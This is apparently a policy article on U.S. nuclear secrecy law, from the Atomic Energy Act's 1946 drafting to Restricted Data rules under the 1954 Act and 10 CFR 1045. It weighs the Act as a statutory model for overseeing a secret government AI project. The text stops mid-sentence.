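# Atomic Energy Act secrecy as a statutory alternative to executive classification

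## How the United States makes information secret by order and by statute

The Atomic Energy Act is the U.S. law that governs information about nuclear weapons. Congress passed it in 1946, rewrote it in 1954 and has amended it many times since. The federal government keeps almost all its other secrets, from the names of spies to the range of a missile, under an executive order, which a later president can change. For nuclear information, Congress wrote the rule itself, and for three decades a congressional committee oversaw the agency that applied it. This arrangement has drawn new interest from people who expect the government to build very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) in secret and who doubt that a president should control that secret alone.

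### Secrecy by presidential order

In executive classification, the ordinary system, officials acting under a president's order decide item by item which information needs protection. The current rules come from President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which has remained in force through three changes of administration. No published order had replaced it by early December 2026. Information classified under it is called national security information.

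An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. First, the official must have original classification authority, the power to decide initially that information is classified. The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials designated by the president have this power, as does anyone to whom they have delegated it in writing. Second, the information must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. Third, the information must fall within one of eight subject categories. One of these, "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", is broad enough to cover most of advanced AI. Fourth, the official must reasonably expect the information's unauthorised release to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

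The expected damage also determines the classification level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

An engineer at a defence contractor who finds a weakness in a radar has no authority to classify the finding, so must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. An official who classifies it marks the document with the classification level, the official's name or position, the reason, and a date when the secrecy will lapse. That date is usually within ten years and, with few exceptions, no more than 25 years away. Anyone who later quotes the finding copies the marking into the new document. This copying, called derivative classification, requires no original classification authority and accounts for nearly all marking. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*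 (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) reports 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year with government-wide data.

To read the engineer's report, a person then needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. A clearance means that an agency head or someone acting for one has found the person eligible. Under the order, need to know is a determination "within the executive branch" that the person requires the information for a lawful and authorised government function. For exceptionally vulnerable secrets, six senior officials or their principal deputies can set up a special access programme, which has extra controls and deliberately keeps the number of readers small.

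The official who classified the report, that official's successor or supervisor, or someone with delegated authority can declassify it. The Director of National Intelligence can declassify material on intelligence sources and methods across the intelligence agencies. Records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified after 25 years unless one of nine exemptions applies, some of which can extend secrecy to 50 years or more. An interagency panel hears appeals, and the president can change its decisions.

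The authority for executive classification comes mainly from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief and head of the executive branch. Congress has legislated only limited parts of the system. A 1994 provision, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Procedures* (2014), requires the president to set rules on access to classified information by executive order or regulation. Presidents can and do rewrite the rest of the system without Congress.

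Franklin Roosevelt issued the first executive order on classification in 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*. Bill Clinton's 1995 order, abridged in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Order 12,958* (1995), replaced one from 1982. Clinton and his two successors could each change the classification rules without asking Congress. Clinton's order barred officials from classifying anything when they had significant doubt about the need. George W. Bush removed that sentence in 2003, and Barack Obama restored it in 2009, in a form that gives no one a right to enforce it in court.

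The same freedom extends to release. DiMolfetta's *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (2026) reports that in July 2026 President Trump said Bill Pulte, one of his appointees, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. One former official said Pulte could release a lot if he did not care about ruining cyber exploits or getting people killed. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026) describes a far slower release. The board, which can only advise, had urged the release of historically significant records on the attacks for nearly two decades. It wrote to Trump again in June 2026, and the records came out on the 25th anniversary of the attacks.

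### The nuclear exception

Under its general provisions, Executive Order 13526 does not override the Atomic Energy Act, which a president cannot change without Congress. The Act defines a category of nuclear weapons and nuclear material information called Restricted Data. Officials must protect, classify and declassify this information as the Act and its regulations direct. They must do the same for Formerly Restricted Data, which is mostly information on the military use of nuclear weapons that officials have removed from the Restricted Data category but still keep classified.

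Congress defined which nuclear information was secret, put one body in charge of it and had another oversee the system. The later history of atomic secrecy is largely about what happened to that definition and those two bodies.

A statutory definition sets what information is secret. Officials interpret it, and broad wording leaves them plenty of room, but only Congress can change the words. The categories in the presidential order serve a similar purpose, but any president can revise them. The order also covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. The Atomic Energy Act's definition has no such limit, and the government has read it to cover ideas that private citizens work out for themselves. This difference matters a good deal for AI because private companies hold so much of the knowledge. A private laboratory's own discovery would normally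 fall outside the order unless the government had paid for the work or gained control of the result.

The Atomic Energy Act puts a single agency in charge of guarding nuclear secrets and deciding what may be released. Congress first gave the job to the Atomic Energy Commission, a five-member civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme from 1947 until its abolition in January 1975. The Department of Energy does it now, under a secretary who sits in the president's cabinet. Under executive classification, no single agency is in charge, and agencies guard the information they originate. Harper describes the State Department approving a document for release, only for the Central Intelligence Agency to overrule it.

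An overseer is a body of legislators with a legal right to know what the custodian is doing while it is doing it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of 18 members of the House and Senate, was the overseer from 1946 to 1977. The nearest equivalent under the presidential order is the Information Security Oversight Office, a unit of the National Archives. It can inspect agencies and hear complaints, but the president must approve its director's appointment, and the office reports to the president.

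Calls for Congress to legislate more widely on secrecy predate concerns about AI, which focus on what a few officials might do while keeping one very large secret. In the 1990s the Moynihan Commission, a bipartisan inquiry, recommended a statute that would allow classification only where officials could show a need for it. Harper writes that lawmakers largely ignored this advice and urges them to take it up again. Both the commission and Harper object to overclassification, in which the executive branch, left to itself, makes too many secrets and keeps them too long.

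### A government AI project

That secret would be a government project to build the most capable AI systems, partly or wholly out of public view. The idea reached a wide audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*. Fortune (2025) wrote that, to most people, he seemed to appear overnight.

In the chapter *IV. The Project* of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. He argued for this partly because he thought no private company could stop Chinese intelligence from stealing model weights, the numbers learned in training that make an AI model work. He also found it absurd that a chief executive should have sole control of what would at first be the most powerful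 military weapon. He pictured an arrangement like the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government, rather than soldiers taking over the laboratories. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security side of trade with China, endorsed the idea. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They listed two specific actions: multiyear contracting authority for the executive branch, and a "DX rating", which moves a programme's orders to the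 front of suppliers' queues. Neither action dealt with secrecy or oversight. When Axios (2025) asked what the project would involve, commissioner Michael Kuiken said that it had to mean contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) did devote chapters to the chain of command and ownership of such a project.

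In May 2026, Dubach reviewed the essay's predictions in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track, while most of the political ones had not. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not approved the trillions of dollars the essay predicted, and the government had not invoked the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industrial production, for any such project. Some of the deadlines run to 2028, so the forecast may still prove correct.

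The stated federal policy is to work "collaboratively with the private sector", in the words of the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). It also calls for a classified process to measure what models can do in cyber operations. In a memorandum that month, the president asked for closer ties with AI companies and told agencies to guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). At the end of 2026, private companies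 still build the leading American models. None of this amounts to a government AI project, although such a project could be secret, as the Manhattan Project was until the bombing of Hiroshima.

### Executive capture

Executive capture is the use of a secret programme by a president or a small group of officials for their own ends, shielded by their control over what others may know. AI would make the power they could gain unusually large. Aschenbrenner thought it quite plausible that the head of a private laboratory with superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, could overthrow the United States government without the help of the laboratory's employees, because AI would already have taken over most of their work. He used this to argue against leaving the technology in private hands, but it applies equally to a president or to whichever official the president puts in charge.

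Officials who wanted to misuse secrecy would start by restricting access. The executive branch decides who needs to know, so the people who run a programme can exclude a rival department or a sceptical general by finding that they do not need the information. A special access programme restricts access further, and in extraordinarily sensitive cases an agency head may limit the Information Security Oversight Office's access to its director alone. If a member of the public requests records, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that they exist if their existence is itself secret. The officials who control access also control release, so they can publish the successes and withhold the rest.

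The Obama administration's order forbids classifying information to conceal violations of law or to spare an agency embarrassment. Employees who hold classified information may challenge its status, and the order promises them protection from retribution. Officials who knowingly misclassify information can lose their jobs. The oversight office's director can require an agency to declassify information it has wrongly classified, but the agency can appeal to the president, and the information stays secret in the meantime. If an agency head objects to letting the office see certain information, the office can't see it until the president decides. These are reasonable safeguards against a department that hides its mistakes from the White House, but they do little to restrain the White House itself because the president decides both kinds of dispute.

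A sceptic may reply that the order was never meant to be the only safeguard. Congress controls the money, other statutes require agencies to report secret defence and intelligence programmes to its committees, and officers can refuse unlawful orders. Aschenbrenner made a similar argument. He wrote that the army could already seize power if it wanted to, but that long-standing laws, courts and norms prevent it, whereas the special governance structures of AI laboratories collapsed the first time anyone tested them. The reply has force, but these safeguards depend on people without access to the secret finding out that something is wrong. A court can act only if someone brings a case, and a committee can control spending only if it knows what the money is buying. Refusal by officers would also be a weaker safeguard if, as Aschenbrenner assumes, AI does the work of researchers and later of soldiers,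 because fewer people would be in a position to refuse.

He acknowledged part of the difficulty in a footnote, recalling that Congress and even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project and adding, "We probably shouldn't repeat that here." He suggested requiring Senate confirmation for the new project's key officials. That would give senators a say in who ran the project, but they would need a separate right to information to learn what those officials did once confirmed.

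## Writing the Atomic Energy Act, 1945 to 1946

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a committee of members of Congress a right of that kind over the nuclear programme, and it created Restricted Data. Both provisions came out of a year of argument about whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic research. Physicists had started keeping such research secret before the United States had a bomb project.

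### Secrecy before the Act

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, split the uranium atom in December 1938. Within months many physicists saw that a bomb might be possible, and some who had fled Europe for the United States feared that Germany would build one first. In February 1939, one of them, Leo Szilard of Columbia University, began asking colleagues in America, Britain and France to hold back their results. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, they would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but would ask the editors to delay printing. The plan failed that year, partly because messages to the French group went astray and the Americans disagreed about whether it was needed.

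The government's uranium committee had no interest in controlling information. At its meeting in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, which they had already begun to do. The papers they withheld included a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. It indicated that graphite, a form of carbon, would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor to keep a chain reaction going. German scientists got similar measurements wrong and ruled out graphite. They turned to heavy water but never had enough of it for the key experiments. Quist thinks the German programme might have looked significantly different if its scientists had seen the American result.

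In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit turned these private decisions into a procedure. A committee of scientists reviewed papers on fission before publication and sent the sensitive ones to a short list of researchers. Those papers would eventually appear in print under their original dates. No official had asked for this arrangement, and no law required it.

Civilians also introduced compartmentalization, the rule that each person learns only what their task requires. The National Defense Research Committee, a scientist-led body that matched new research to military needs, adopted it in 1940 to convince the armed forces that professors could keep secrets. After the Army took over the bomb work in 1942, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, enforced the rule so strictly that it significantly delayed the work at least once. Compartmentalization also kept most of Congress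 from learning about the project. A few senior members got the funding passed, and their colleagues voted for it without knowing its purpose.

### The War Department's bill and McMahon's

Groves expected Congress to continue this system after the war. In the last weeks of the fighting, military lawyers drafted a bill with help from Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had led wartime research (Wellerstein, 2013, *Liminal 1946*). It became known as the May-Johnson bill after its House and Senate sponsors, who introduced it on 3 October 1945. It would have let the military keep control of nuclear research and development.

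Its approach to secrecy was conventional. A new commission would write rules about what was secret, much as the Army and Navy did, and people who broke them would face prosecution. Wellerstein calls this "a little bit of a blank check" because the commission could have widened the rules whenever it liked.

Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, but many of the staff at the project's Chicago and Oak Ridge sites did not. They had put up with military control during the war and saw no reason to accept it in peacetime. They particularly disliked the penalties for security violations, which were up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Chicago group enlisted Edward Levi, a law professor, who argued that the government should not back a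 bill that amounted to a judgement on how best to do research.

They also argued that the bomb held no secret that guards could protect, as Wellerstein explains in *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?* (2022). A plan for an invasion stays secret if nobody gives it away, but any country with good physicists and a well-funded laboratory could discover how fission works. Secrecy would therefore slow American research without stopping the Soviet Union from building a bomb. The campaign succeeded, with Senator Arthur Vandenberg holding up the bill in the Senate and President Truman withdrawing his support before the end of the year.

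Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy, became its chairman, and introduced a substitute bill on 20 December 1945. It put civilians in charge of the entire atomic energy program, including the bombs. Groves told the senators that the bill's security provisions were weak, that it gave the military too small a role, and that a full-time commission would attract less eminent members than a part-time one.

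### The attempt to leave basic science free

McMahon's first draft let basic scientific information circulate freely and restricted only the related technical information. Wellerstein compares this with the treatment of other weapons: the idea of a tank is not secret, though the details of a particular tank may be. Anyone who gave away such details would be subject to the Espionage Act of 1917, the general law against passing on defence secrets, so atomic energy would need no secrecy law of its own.

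The military had two objections. Its lawyers doubted that the Espionage Act protected information itself, rather than documents and objects. Its officers doubted that anyone could separate basic from technical information in practice, and the carbon measurement supports them. How strongly an element absorbs neutrons is a fact of basic physics, but in 1940 it was also reactor engineering, and Germany may have missed its best route to plutonium because of it. McMahon's first draft would presumably have left it unrestricted. Quist writes that Congress eventually decided that atomic weapons, atomic power and atomic science were largely inseparable.

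In February 1946 Groves leaked to the press that Igor Gouzenko, a clerk who had defected from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had exposed a spy ring in Canada. Groves was not especially worried about the ring, because he had kept the Canadians away from whatever he considered important. But the story was the public's first news of Soviet atomic spying, and it influenced McMahon's committee, which was still working on the bill. In April the committee replaced the section on "dissemination of information" with one on "control of information", created Restricted Data, and gave the armed forces a formal link to the new commission.

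The new definition went through several awkward versions. The committee wanted wide secrecy but did not trust any agency with the power to extend it, so it wrote the whole field into the definition and allowed the commission only to remove information from it. McMahon explained that the commission "can only reduce—it can not enlarge—the scope of the crime". The May-Johnson bill would have let officials decide that scope.

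Few scientists fought the change. Their movement had lost momentum by the spring, Wellerstein writes, and they mostly wanted a law that kept the military from running everything. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June. The House added Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigations of people with access to Restricted Data, and made death the new maximum penalty for betraying that data. It approved its version by 265 to 79 on 20 July, according to the encyclopaedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Six days later, the two houses agreed on a compromise that kept both additions, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

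### The secrecy provisions as signed

Section 10 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* defines Restricted Data as "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or generating power from that material. The only exception is data that the Commission decides it can publish without harming the common defence and security.

Under the Act's disclosure clauses, revealing Restricted Data was a crime only if the person intended to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, or had reason to believe that the disclosure would do so. A person who intended either result faced up to 20 years in prison and a $20,000 fine, while one who only had reason to believe it would follow faced up to ten years and $10,000. A court could impose death or life imprisonment only if the jury recommended it and the defendant had meant to injure the United States. No prosecution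 could begin unless the attorney general, a presidential appointee, expressly directed it.

Section 16 let the Commission ask a court to stop anyone who was "about to engage" in a violation. On its face, this clause permitted prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before publication. A law review article that the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found no sign in the legislative history that Congress knew the clause could stop a newspaper or magazine from publishing.

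Congress also told the Commission to follow two competing principles. It was to encourage the free exchange of ideas that science depends on, but it could share nothing with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. This shut out Britain and Canada, which had contributed technology and people to the wartime project. McMahon reportedly said later that he would have framed the Act differently had he known how large Britain's part was and what the governments had already agreed about postwar cooperation, facts that wartime secrecy had apparently kept from him.

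The Act left the Commission to decide day to day what information to release. When the commissioners first met, in November 1946, they adopted the Army's existing system. Groves had asked leading project scientists for declassification rules in November 1945, once he saw that Congress would be slow to act, and an office was applying them by March 1946.

### The Commission and its overseers

The president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent and chose one as chairman. After an initial two years, terms were to run for five years and expire one at a time, so that a new president would inherit most of the Commission. The Act let the president remove a member for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". It gave no other grounds, and the natural reading is that a president could not dismiss a commissioner over a policy disagreement. The president also appointed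 the general manager, who ran the agency from day to day and had no such protection.

The Act gave the civilian Commission control over materials as well as people. It owned all fissionable material in the country and, apart from small research facilities, every plant that could produce it. Private citizens could not make or own an atomic weapon, and a company needed a licence to handle significant quantities of uranium once it had been mined. This monopoly greatly reduced the need for secrecy, since a person who knew how to build a bomb still had no lawful way to get the material.

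The act gave the armed forces a Military Liaison Committee, made up of officials from the War and Navy Departments. The Commission had to keep the committee fully informed and consult it on every matter the committee considered relevant to military uses, including the control of weapons information. If the committee objected to the Commission's action or inaction, it could appeal to the secretaries of war and the navy, either of whom could take the matter to the president for a final decision. A serving or retired officer also had to direct the Division of Military Application, one of the Commission's four divisions. These provisions were a large concession in a law that the scientists had wanted in order to keep soldiers out, although civilians still made the decisions.

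Section 15 created the Joint Committee, with nine senators and nine representatives and no more than five members from each chamber belonging to the same party. The Commission had to volunteer information to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" about the Commission's activities, whereas ordinary committees had to ask for information. The Joint Committee could also compel witnesses and documents, hire its own experts, and consider every bill that dealt mainly with atomic energy.

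The duty to inform had limits that matter to anyone who wants to copy it. It applied only to the Commission, so this section did not require the War Department or the White House to tell the Joint Committee anything. The 1946 text gave the Joint Committee no power to block a decision, although the committee later became far more powerful. Section 19 also let Congress set aside money that the Commission could account for simply by certifying that it had spent it, so ordinary auditors would never examine that spending.

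### Whether the drafters meant private ideas to be secret

"Born secret" is the doctrine that information fitting the statutory definition is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. Under this doctrine, a student who works out a bomb design alone in a library has created Restricted Data. The words "all data" in the statute allow this reading. In a later book on nuclear secrecy, Wellerstein writes cautiously that the statute "was open to the interpretation" (quoted in Harris (2021), *How nuclear information has been hidden*).

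The drafters do not seem to have intended the Act's secrecy rules to cover privately generated data. In a reply to a reader of his 1946 chronology, Wellerstein writes that they were not thinking about such data at all. The Act gave the Commission a monopoly over most nuclear technology, and the government already ran the whole field in practice, so secret nuclear knowledge was government knowledge. This changed within a decade as private companies moved into nuclear power. The law review article reached a similar view from the legislative record, finding "considerable" evidence that Congress thought of Restricted Data as information the government owned and controlled. It added that the 1946 Act gave the Commission no power to impose security clearances on people unconnected with the government.

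Government lawyers said the opposite in 1979, when they tried to stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. They told the court that Congress had known such information needed protection before any official acted, and had thought secrecy from birth necessary. Section 11 of the Act partly supports this. It required anyone who made an invention useful for producing fissionable material or for an atomic weapon to report it to the Commission, usually within 60 days, unless the inventor applied for a patent. Congress had therefore recognized that private people might invent such things. But it dealt with these inventions in the section on patents and compensation, and requiring reports would have been largely pointless if Congress had assumed that the Commission already controlled everything anyone thought of.

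Wellerstein's account fits the evidence better. The committee was trying to limit the Commission, and its device, which Wellerstein calls "too-clever-by-half", required Congress to declare the whole subject secret in advance. Because no official could widen the definition later, it had to cover everything that might ever need to be secret. The wording meant that it also applied to private citizens, and nobody seems to have worked through what that would mean for free speech.

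### What the drafters feared

In the autumn of 1945, opponents of the May-Johnson bill mainly feared military control. That fear was strong enough to defeat the bill, even though the Army had written it and the president had at first supported it. By April 1946, fear of leaks had become stronger than fear of military control in the replacement bill's provisions on information. The scientists kept the civilian Commission but lost the open science they had wanted it for. On secrecy alone, Wellerstein judges the result "much worse than May-Johnson".

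Restraining the president was at most a minor aim. The Energy Department's Office of Nuclear and National Security Information says a statute was chosen over an executive order because a statute binds all citizens, and both Congress and the president wanted strict enforcement. The Act relied on the president to restrain the generals. The president set the amount of fissionable material to be made each year, and the Commission could build bombs only with the president's express consent, renewed at least annually. The president could also order the Commission to hand weapons to the armed forces. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that people often cite this last power as the legal basis for a president's authority to launch nuclear weapons, although it concerns who holds the weapons and the Act contains nothing about their use.

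Some provisions still limited the president. Congress fixed the definition, protected the commissioners from dismissal at will and required them to inform the Joint Committee, and no president could undo any of this by order. McMahon explained the fixed definition as a check on the Commission. According to the Act's statement of purpose, the reporting duty was meant to keep Congress "currently informed" so that it could legislate further on a technology whose effects nobody could yet predict.

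## How Restricted Data works under the 1954 Act

Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in August 1954, mainly to let private companies build and run nuclear plants. The law now in force, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, is formally the 1946 Act as amended by that rewrite and later laws. The rewrite kept Restricted Data but gave officials a way to move information out of the category without publishing it. The text still assigns this task to "the Commission", although the Department of Energy now performs it.

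### The definition

The CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982) reproduce Section 11(y), which defines Restricted Data as "all data" on any of three subjects.

The weapons clause covers "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". Congress added the word "design" in 1954. "Utilization" includes military matters, such as where the weapons are and how powerful they are.

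The materials clause covers "the production of special nuclear material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, which can fuel either a reactor or a bomb. A new way of enriching uranium therefore counts as Restricted Data even if its inventor only wants to sell reactor fuel.

The energy clause covers "the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy". Read literally, it makes the engineering of every civilian nuclear power station secret, although officials have since released most of that information.

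The definition excludes data that officials have declassified or removed from the category under section 142 of the Act. All other data on the three subjects is Restricted Data from the start, whereas under executive classification, information is open until an official classifies it. Congress adopted the 1954 definition again in December 2025, for a new part of the U.S. Code on nuclear weapons programmes.

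Information can become Restricted Data without an official classifying it. Wellerstein describes the classification officer's job as identifying Restricted Data within a document, rather than declaring the document to be Restricted Data. The information also does not have to belong to the government. The definition depends only on subject matter, so on its face it covers information in a student's notebook, a foreign government's blueprint or the output of an AI model.

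The Energy Department's own regulation, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), usually called 10 CFR 1045, softens both features. Under it, new information that fits the definition is only presumed to be Restricted Data until the director of the department's Office of Classification decides. To classify the information, the director must reasonably expect its release to cause undue risk to the common defence and security, and must have no significant doubt about the need to classify it.

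If a private person produced the information without a government contract, only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can classify it. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The department must then announce the classification in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, though the notice need not give any details. Secrecy News (2021) called the policy "constitutionally questionable" and dated its most recent use to 2001.

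This procedure is hard to reconcile with the born secret doctrine. If a student's bomb design is secret from the moment the student draws it, the secretary has nothing left to classify. Under the regulation, the department "may classify" private information, which fits better with a status that begins when the secretary signs than with a signature that confirms a status the design already had. In practice, then, an official's decision matters more than the doctrine's name suggests. However, a regulation cannot narrow a statute, and a later secretary could amend the procedure and rely on the statutory definition alone.

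### Declassification and transfer

Section 142 lets the Energy Department decide alone whether to declassify most Restricted Data. The department must determine "from time to time" which data it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security", and must then declassify them. It must also keep the whole category under continuous review. But the department judges the risk itself, and section 142 does not define "undue".

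For data that relate mainly to the military use of nuclear weapons, the Energy and Defense departments must agree that publication would not pose an "unreasonable risk". If they disagree, the president decides. Section 142 does not define the difference between an unreasonable risk and an undue one, and 10 CFR 1045 uses "undue risk" for both.

The regulation lists seven considerations that officials must weigh. Several concern harm, such as whether the information would help another country or terrorists build a weapon, expose an American weapon to countermeasures, or damage foreign relations. Another is whether the information is already so widely known that keeping it classified would damage the classification system's credibility. The considerations favouring release are the benefit to public discussion, education and economic growth, and any savings or public acceptance it would bring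 to a government programme.

The two departments can also move data into Formerly Restricted Data if they agree that the data relate mainly to military use and that the government can adequately safeguard them as defence information. This transclassification makes the information easier for the armed forces to handle. But the government still cannot share it with another country or a regional alliance except under the Act's own cooperation agreements.

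Because the definition covers all data, it includes data about other countries' bombs and reactors. An American intelligence report on a foreign enrichment plant could contain Restricted Data even if no American had worked on the plant. The Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence can move such information into a category called Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information if they agree that intelligence work requires the move and that ordinary protections are adequate. The category excludes American, British and Canadian nuclear secrets. Information leaves the category when the department declassifies comparable American data.

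Officials can reverse both kinds of transfer. Congress added this power in 2013, after a 2011 request to reclassify some data. The Energy Department and its partner agency must find that the reasons for the transfer no longer apply or have weakened, that the information would be better protected as Restricted Data, and that restoring it serves national security. Formerly Restricted Data can return only if it concerns weapon design, so the departments cannot restore deployment figures, for example. This limit does not apply to foreign nuclear information.

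The president has no stated role in any of these transfers. Section 142 lets the president settle disputes only over publication, so if the Defense Department wants to transfer data and the Energy Department refuses, the data stay in their current category.

### Penalties and court orders

The Act's criminal provisions depend heavily on what the accused intended or knew. The U.S. Code places sections 224 and 225 under *Communication of Restricted Data* and sections 226 and 227 under *Disclosure of Restricted Data*.

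| Section | Conduct | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224(a) | Disclosing Restricted Data to anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison, or a term of years and a $100,000 fine |
| 224(b) | Disclosing Restricted Data to anyone | Reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
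| 225 | Acquiring Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison, or a term of years and a $100,000 fine |
| 226 | Removing, hiding, altering or destroying Restricted Data used in American nuclear work | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison, or a term of years and a $20,000 fine |
| 227 | Disclosure by a current or former official, service member, contractor or licensee to an unauthorised person | Knowledge of, or reason to believe, both that the data are Restricted Data and that the recipient is unauthorised | A $12,500 fine |

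Section 224 applies to anyone who has the data, "lawfully or unlawfully", so it covers a journalist as well as a weapons designer. But an official who tells a friend how a warhead works, with no reason to expect harm to the United States or an advantage to another country, faces only the fine in section 227, which was $2,500 until 1999. Congress abolished the death penalty for these crimes in 1969. Prosecutors now have ten years to bring charges under sections 224 to 226.

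These sections all refer to Restricted Data, so on their face they do not cover Formerly Restricted Data, which officials have by definition removed from that category. Documents containing Formerly Restricted Data must still carry a warning of "administrative and criminal sanctions", presumably because the Espionage Act can apply. Prosecutors have also relied mainly on that older law against atomic spies. Wellerstein notes that they used it to convict Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, and judges that it has been entirely adequate for such cases.

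Section 232, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Injunction proceedings*, lets the government act before a disclosure. If the Energy Department judges that someone has violated the Act or is about to, the attorney general can ask a court to stop them. The department must show the court that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The government relied on this power in its 1979 case against The Progressive over the magazine's hydrogen bomb article. The presidential order on classification has no equivalent provision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Violations*, a rule for companies that hold nuclear secrets, provides for injunctions under the Act, but for national security information it refers only to the order's requirements and sanctions.

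### The Energy Department's regulation

The Department of Energy first issued government-wide rules on Restricted Data in 1997 and replaced them in 2018, as its *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) explains. The current version of 10 CFR 1045 binds every executive agency with access to Restricted Data and anyone who produces information that might qualify.

An engineer at a weapons laboratory who writes a report must protect it as a working paper until a trained classifier has checked it. The classifier compares it with the department's classification guides, which list what is secret and at what level. If no guide covers the subject, the report goes to the Office of Classification. The office has 30 days to find existing guidance that applies and 90 days to make a new determination. Everyone must treat the report as at least Secret until the office responds. The department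 reviews its guides at least every five years.

Officials start from lists of presumptions. They presume that detailed weapon designs, including those of retired weapons, are Restricted Data, as are weapons' vulnerabilities, deployments and yields, and the critical steps in making nuclear material. They presume that basic science, most civilian reactor technology and the general effects of nuclear weapons are unclassified. The department has thus restored much of the distinction between basic science and weapons technology that McMahon's committee gave up in 1946. But it did so by regulation, so it can change the lists without Congress.

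Officials may not use any of the Act's categories to conceal crimes, inefficiency or mistakes, to prevent embarrassment, or to withhold information that concerns only public health or the environment. People with access can challenge a classification, and the regulation forbids retaliation against employees who do. The final decision stays with the Energy Department, or with the Defense Department for some Formerly Restricted Data. The interagency panel that hears appeals over national security information has no jurisdiction over these challenges. Presidents can change that panel's decisions, so excluding it closes one route by which a president could overrule the department, but also removes the only independent reviewer.

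None of this information becomes public automatically with age, as most historical records under the presidential order do. An authorised official must release it. Congress reinforced this rule with a provision in the U.S. Code's *Classified Information* that barred the energy secretary from carrying out President Clinton's automatic declassification scheme where it could release Restricted Data. According to the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, Congress repealed and restated that provision in December 2025. Another provision in the U.S. Code calls for a page-by-page search of records covered by the current order, unless officials have found them highly unlikely to contain nuclear secrets.

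Leaked information remains Restricted Data. If a newspaper prints a genuine design detail, people with access may not confirm it or comment on its accuracy, and the Department of Energy will consider declassifying it only if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough.

### Three papers on a president's desk

A president might have a laboratory engineer's sketch of the inside of a warhead, an unpublished count of warheads in the current stockpile, and an embassy cable about arms control talks. Different rules govern each, although all three might be called nuclear secrets.

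The sketch is Restricted Data. The Energy Department can release it if it finds that publication would pose no undue risk. It doesn't need the Defense Department's agreement, because the sketch concerns design more than military use. A member of the public cannot request a mandatory declassification review of a purely technical drawing like this.

The Act lets the president share the sketch abroad in some circumstances, but not publish it. Section 144, in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, lets the president authorise the Energy Department to exchange weapon design data with a country that has made substantial progress on nuclear weapons. The exchange must be necessary to improve that country's weapons, and the president must determine that it will promote American security without unreasonable risk. The other country must also be contributing substantially to mutual defence, and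 the two governments must have a formal cooperation agreement.

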